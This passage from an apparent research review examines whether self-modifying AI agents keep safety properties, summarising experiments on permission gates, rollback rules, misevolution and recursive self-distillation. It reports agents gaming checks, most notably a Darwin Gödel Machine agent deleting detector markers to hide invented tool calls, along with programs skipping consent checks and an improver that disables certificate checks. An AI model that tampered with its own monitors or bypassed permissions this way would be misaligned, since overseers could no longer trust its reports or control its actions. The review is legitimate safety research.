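*Designing for perpetual control* (Ellen, 2025) compares hopes of controlling such a system forever with hopes of escaping the laws of physics. But physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break well-tested laws, and nobody has established a comparable law about control. Von Neumann and Gács showed that correction can keep up with noise indefinitely in some systems. Their results do not cover machinery that rewrites its own rules, but they mean that the impossibility of lasting control needs a proof specific to such machinery. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ellen's post wrote that humanity is also a system that never stops learning, so the same reasoning should apply to people. Petillo's summary offers the partial answer that people depend on the living world and suffer when they damage it, whereas machines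 would not.

### How fast selection could act

Critics often say that evolution is too slow to matter. One commenter on *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* expected selection to be so weak, and advanced AI so good at limiting errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the Sun dies. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) calculated that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000. Such a new mutation has only about a 6% chance of spreading at all.

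Ellen's *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* (2025) accepts that biological evolution was slow but argues that machines would not be limited to that pace. If a generation is the five-year life of hardware, 768 generations take 3,840 years. They take about 15 years if factories replace parts every week, and about two if software spreads to new machines every day. Ellen adds that machines would start with abilities copied from people instead of evolving them from nothing, and that learning produces much better variants than random mutation.

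Ellen also objects that an advantage is rarely constant. The gene for sickle cell disease protects people against malaria but is harmful where there is no malaria. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's calculation, but a changing advantage makes selection slower as well as less predictable, because a variant that gains one year may lose the next.

Landry estimates that selection would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the ecosystem. Neither Landry nor Ellen has published a calculation of the rate, which Ellen describes as "above my paygrade". Ellen does argue that if technology's energy use keeps growing as it has for a thousand years, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. But this is an extrapolation of economic growth, not an estimate of how quickly selection works, and it would apply equally to a civilisation without AI.

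A shorter generation time speeds the loss of a property only if a variant spreads faster than correction removes it. Otherwise, the variant disappears sooner. If correction is too weak, software could lose a property within a few years, and 500 years would be a generous estimate of how long it would last.

Several commenters suggested that if the process did take centuries, a loyal AI might notice it and shut itself down. Petillo thinks this could work for an AI still confined to a laboratory. If the AI had already spread across the world, he suspects that an attempted shutdown would immediately favor whichever parts were hardest to switch off.

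### Rivals and the need to keep learning

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides describing different systems. Finnveden and colleagues assume their institution has no serious rivals. Without that assumption, selection can act even if every system preserves its own values perfectly. Suppose two companies start with equal numbers of AI assistants. One company's assistants check permissions and grow in number by 10% a year, while the other's skip the checks and grow by 11%. Neither kind ever changes, but after 500 years the careless assistants outnumber the careful ones by about 92 to 1. In Price's equation, the term for changes during copying is zero, but the covariance between checking permissions and growth is nonzero from the start because the two kinds grow at different rates. Only some limit on competition between the assistants would prevent this, because error correction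 inside each one has nothing to correct.

Ellen thinks that selection would also act inside a single system, because its parts differ and new parts replace old ones. Cancer is a precedent, since cells that multiply too fast can kill the body they belong to. But the body also has an immune system that can hold such cells back. Ellen replies that evolution favours an immune system because it helps the body survive, whereas safeguards that protect people would burden the machinery, so selection would remove them. That would follow if versions without the safeguards competed against versions with them. It is less clear how selection would remove the safeguards in a system that has no rivals and whose parts cannot reproduce without central approval.

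The other difference is whether the system has to keep learning. The system Finnveden and colleagues describe can always stagnate as a last resort. Ellen's definition of fully autonomous AI excludes this option because it requires the system to keep learning. Both can therefore be right about their own cases.

A commenter on *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* proposed a design between the two, in which an unchanging core, protected by redundancy, controls other systems that do the learning. Ellen's post argues that such a core would fail because a controller has to keep learning to predict what the rest will do. This seems wrong for the file assistant's permission rule. A permission service that never learns can refuse every deletion that lacks a valid right, however much the assistant behind it changes, and people outside can update the list of rights. Ellen's objection is much stronger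 if the property is loyalty to the company's interests. A core that stopped learning in year one would have to judge advice in year fifty about products, laws and competitors it had no information about, and if it learned about them, it could drift too.

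## Experiments with AI agents that rewrite themselves

Finnveden and colleagues disagree with their critics about systems that nobody has built, but researchers have begun running much smaller self-modifying systems to see which properties they lose. An agent may lose a property because a rewrite breaks it, because the agent's surroundings change, or because the rule for choosing which version runs keeps a broken one in use. More careful editing would prevent bad rewrites, but it would not help a system that keeps running a bad version when it already has a good one.

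### A test bed for permission rules

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, whose work supplied the file assistant example, designed their experiments to separate these causes. Their programs read session data, wrote files inside an allowed folder, used approved tools, or acted on a simulated user's consent. In each generation, a language model acting as editor received a program, the complete rules and some test results, and proposed two new versions. The researchers told it to lower running costs or make the code clearer, and never told it to weaken permissions. But checks added a lot to running costs. In the consent tasks, asking the user added 12 units and acting added 1, so a program could save a lot by asking less often.

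Each test mixed requests with events such as the withdrawal of a permission. The test environment kept its own record of every protected action, so an unauthorised action was recorded even if the program left it out of its output. To count as "fully correct", a program also had to finish the work it was allowed to do, so a program that refused every request did not qualify.

In the main experiment, Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder edited programs for 12 generations from 288 correct starting points. The ordinary gate ran only half of its 24 tests until the fourth generation.

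| Condition | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct at the end | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate, editor asked for lower cost | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Ordinary gate, editor asked for clearer code | 43 | 244 | 33.1% |
| All 24 tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |
| Rollback to an earlier version that passes the checks | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Guard that blocks unauthorised actions | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |

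Here the rewrites broke the property, and an incomplete gate accepted them. Most of the unsafe programs were in the consent tasks. In those tasks, 60 of the 61 changes from safe to unsafe behaviour under the low-cost instruction also reduced the program's cost. One program cut its routine costs from 1,584 units to 396 by reusing consent without checking that it was still current. Editors also broke the rules when told to improve clarity and ignore cost, so cost pressure does not fully explain the failures.

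These savings exclude the cost of testing. When each version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the rewrites saved. When each version handled 100 batches, the total cost of the condition with all 24 tests, including testing, was about 63% of the original program's cost.

### How rejection can keep a failure running

From the fourth generation on, the ordinary gate ran every test and detected most of the unsafe programs, but many stayed in use because of the system's "keep" rule, which retains the current program if it and both proposed replacements fail. In a follow-up with 198 histories, the running program was unsafe in 346 generations after full testing began. In all 346, the gate had rejected the current program and both proposals, and the system had run the current program again. Qwen3 Coder had edited the program in 345 of these cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the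 other.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet the same 42 failed programs to repair, to isolate the effect of the rule. In 14 cases, six for GPT and eight for Sonnet, both proposals also failed. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while restoring the original ended the failure. The proposals and test results were identical under both rules, so the difference came entirely from the choice of which program to run.

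Restoring the original works only while the original is still correct. In 24 histories from another experiment, a new requirement for receipts made every stored program wrong, including the original. The editors produced a correct program within one generation in 23 of these histories and within two in the other. During that extra generation, the keep rule ran an unsafe program and the alternative rule paused. Pausing does little harm when a file assistant can wait, but it would be a poor fallback for software flying an aircraft.

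Recovery also depended on which program was edited. With the original three editors, editing the failed program left 14 of 42 unsafe after six generations, while editing the original program left one. GPT and Sonnet repaired nearly all of them either way.

Checking only an agent's final program can miss earlier failures. In the follow-up, all 66 of Sonnet's histories ended with a correct program, but in 39 of them it had run an unsafe program at some point. Repairing a program does not undo an unauthorised deletion it has already made.

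### Old scores under new rules

A new rule, such as delegated permission, could make programs unsafe even though they had passed every earlier test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that editors soon repaired these programs by continuing to revise the current version, as long as the gate applied the new tests.

Many self-improving systems instead store past versions and their scores in an archive and choose from it. To study this, the researchers ran 48 histories using parts of two existing systems, OpenEvolve and the coding agent from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The rules changed after eight edits, and every program selected before then had passed its tests. Choosing by stored scores kept 22 unsafe programs, all written by GPT, in use through the hundredth edit, although each one's archive contained a correct alternative.

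In one history, a program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but would have scored zero under the new rules. Correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits were already in the archive, but the system kept choosing the one from the third edit. When the researchers recalculated the scores, the system switched to the program from the thirteenth edit before the editor had written anything new.

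They then continued all 48 histories to the sixtieth edit, with and without this refresh:

| | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scores | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

The independent tests combined events in ways the gate's tests did not. One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but a single version number for all of them. Checking request A updated the number, which made an outdated decision about request B look current. Refreshing scores could not expose this fault because the gate's tests did not cover it.

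It also matters which program the system rechecks. In a related comparison, rechecking only the program given to the editor left 132 of 432 running versions unsafe, the same number as rechecking nothing. Rechecking the program about to run left none unsafe on the original tests. Passing earlier tests also did not guarantee that a program was suitable for a rollback. Of 72 programs that had most recently passed the complete old tests, 20 were unsafe under the new rules and 15 failed in other ways.

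All three causes contributed to the 22 failures. The new rules made the programs unsafe, and the stored scores kept them running. The original program had also requested permission every time, but the old tests did not require this, and the rewrites removed it. A faster version of IronFleet could have dropped its check for duplicate messages in the same way.

A separate experiment on customer-service conversations found no loss of compliance as agents evolved. After a simulated user withdrew permission, agents proposed an unauthorised change in 63 of 672 trials before they had evolved and in 57 after six generations. Without the earlier count for comparison, the 57 cases would have looked like damage from self-modification.

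### Agents that learn from experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, made several before-and-after comparisons of this kind. Two of them measured how agents responded to requests for harmful code:

| What changed | Agent | Requests refused | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from three rounds of coding tasks | SE-Agent, using Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
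| Workflow, over 20 rounds of optimisation | AFlow, using Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The model's parameters and the tests stayed the same in both cases, so these losses came from the changes to the agent. The new notes contained strategies for ordinary programming. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them, and the combining step favored detailed answers. Given a harmful request, that step selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation.

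Simple instructions improved safety somewhat. Telling SE-Agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Telling AFlow's combining step to consider safety reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 83.1% to 77.5%.

The losses could be gradual or sudden. Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on coding problems that the models had written themselves, tested their safety every ten steps for 200 steps, and found that it declined steadily. The safety of a customer-service agent with a growing memory was stable until about the sixtieth round and then collapsed. Its logs showed that it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. A monitor designed to detect only slow declines would have missed the collapse.

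Their results on tools reveal serious flaws but are weaker evidence of lost safety, because they do not show that an earlier version of the same agent had done better. Across eight models, agents that created a tool and later reused it behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When agents had to screen 371 samples of software with hidden malicious code, the best model refused only 7.3%. An explicit instruction to look for danger raised the best model's refusals to 69%.

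### An index of goal drift

Measuring refusals is fairly easy. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure drift in goals, using the language model Qwen3-8B on 189 problems in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. The model answered, received feedback and answered again, up to 20 times. Its parameters did not change, so this was repeated revision of answers more than self-modification. After each round, they compared the new answer with the first one:

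```
Goal Drift Index = 0.38 × change in meaning
                 + 0.29 × change in the distribution of answers
                 + 0.21 × change in structure
                 + 0.12 × change in vocabulary
```

The weights came from a small set of answers that people had labelled for drift. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35, below the warning level of 0.44. The model broke none of the explicit rules in programming or mathematics but broke them 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, mostly by making things up.

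Sahoo and colleagues conclude that their safeguards preserved alignment, but they did not run the model without the safeguards and only predict that it would have drifted more. Runs also stopped when the index passed its limit, which would help keep the average low whatever the model was doing. The paper also gives two inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5% and 91.5%.

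The index is also a doubtful measure of goals. Correcting a wrong answer changes its meaning and so raises the index. "Delete the folder after asking" and "delete the folder without asking" differ by one word, but only the first respects permissions. The explicit rules are better evidence because each one states what counts as a violation.

### An agent that removed the evidence

The agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* edits its own Python code, including its tools and its way of working. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but tests its rewrites instead of proving that they help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran it on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose parameters stayed fixed. After 80 rewrites, its success on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. Performance improved less when the original agent made all the rewrites, so the agent had also become better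 at rewriting itself.

A new version entered the archive only if it ran and could still edit code. This check preserved the agents' ability to keep modifying themselves but did not test for safety. The researchers found no harmful behaviour in that experiment.

When the researchers gave the agent a different objective, they found that Claude sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call, with invented results, without using any tool. To detect this, they had the agent's code add special markers whenever it really used a tool. If Claude reproduced the markers in ordinary text, it was imitating a tool call. They scored each version of the agent on three tasks, with a maximum of 2, and ran 150 rounds of rewriting.

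One version scored 1.67 by filtering out some of the invented tool calls. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two rewrites by deleting the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector then had nothing to find, even though Claude could still invent tool results.

This loss came from the rewrite, and the scoring rule rewarded it. Hiding the detector's code from the agent had made such cheating less frequent but did not prevent it, because the agent could still edit the code that produced the detector's evidence. Protecting a gate therefore also requires protecting the evidence it relies on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' test environment met this condition by recording protected actions itself.

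### Traits passed from one model to the next

Most of these agents rewrote notes, workflows and tools, which people can read. A model that trains its successor changes parameters, which nobody can read in the same way. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a simple version of this process. In each round, a model is trained to respond to a request alone as it would if the request came with a short remark, such as "Excellent". The trained model then becomes the teacher for the next round.

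The researchers began with 20 harmful requests that the models refused or answered safely. After repeated rounds with the remark "Excellent", they tested the models on 440 other harmful requests. Compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. The remark "I like Owls" also had a large effect. The control remark, "Do not help with my request", left compliance about the same or lowered it. These figures are close to worst-case because the researchers reported the training stage at which the models scored as most harmful.

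Feedback from a simulated user raised Qwen's compliance from 31% to as much as 64%, even though the user praised the model's refusals. Randomly chosen harmless training requests did not have this effect, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues were able to find harmless requests that did. The model's performance on mathematics and instruction following did not decline, so a gate that tested only those abilities would have approved every successor.

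This loss came from the training itself, which had no safety gate. *ReSI* (2026) describes a process with a gate that promotes a new model only if it is safer than the current one, still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests. If no candidate qualifies, the process keeps the current model and stops. Such a gate should reject a successor that has become much more willing to help with harmful requests. But keeping the current model is safe only if that model still meets the rules, as the experiments with rejected programs showed.

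Inspecting the training data may not reveal what a successor will inherit. Cloud and colleagues asked a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. Student models trained only on the numbers sometimes acquired the obsession. Researchers dispute how widely this happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the transfer does not require teacher and student to share their starting parameters, training data, size or architecture. If such transfer is common, successors may inherit good traits without anyone arranging it, but they may also inherit bad traits that a filter on the data would miss, as Thompson's infection passed through clean source code.

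### Longer histories and changing improvers

These histories are far shorter than the million changes Yudkowsky had in mind. With rollback, all 3,456 versions that ran in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' main experiment were fully correct. These were not independent trials, but even if they had been, they would show with 95% confidence only that the risk per change was below about 1 in 1,150. A million changes would require a risk of 1 in 100 million per change.

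Some of the results compare a system at only two points in time. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that a change in behaviour after one round of training does not establish drift across many updates. Similarly, Shao and colleagues' comparison of AFlow before and after optimisation shows a loss, but not how it developed or whether it would continue.

The clearest results also concern properties with clear tests, such as whether a program had permission for an action, which the test environment could check. There is no such test for whether a program still pursues a given goal, so success in preserving permissions is only weak evidence that the same methods would preserve a goal.

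Most of the experiments also kept the improver fixed. The editors used by Zhang, Wang and colleagues never changed, and the Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its underlying model or the rules of its archive. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that research on systems that revise and reuse their own method of improvement had focused more on gains in ability than on whether constraints survived.

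One exception is an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can edit both an agent and the procedure that improves it. Some of its practice tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates. To get the agent through these tasks, the improvement procedure added an instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for unrelated tasks. Further evolution on clean tasks did not remove it, presumably because skipping the checks did not lower the score.
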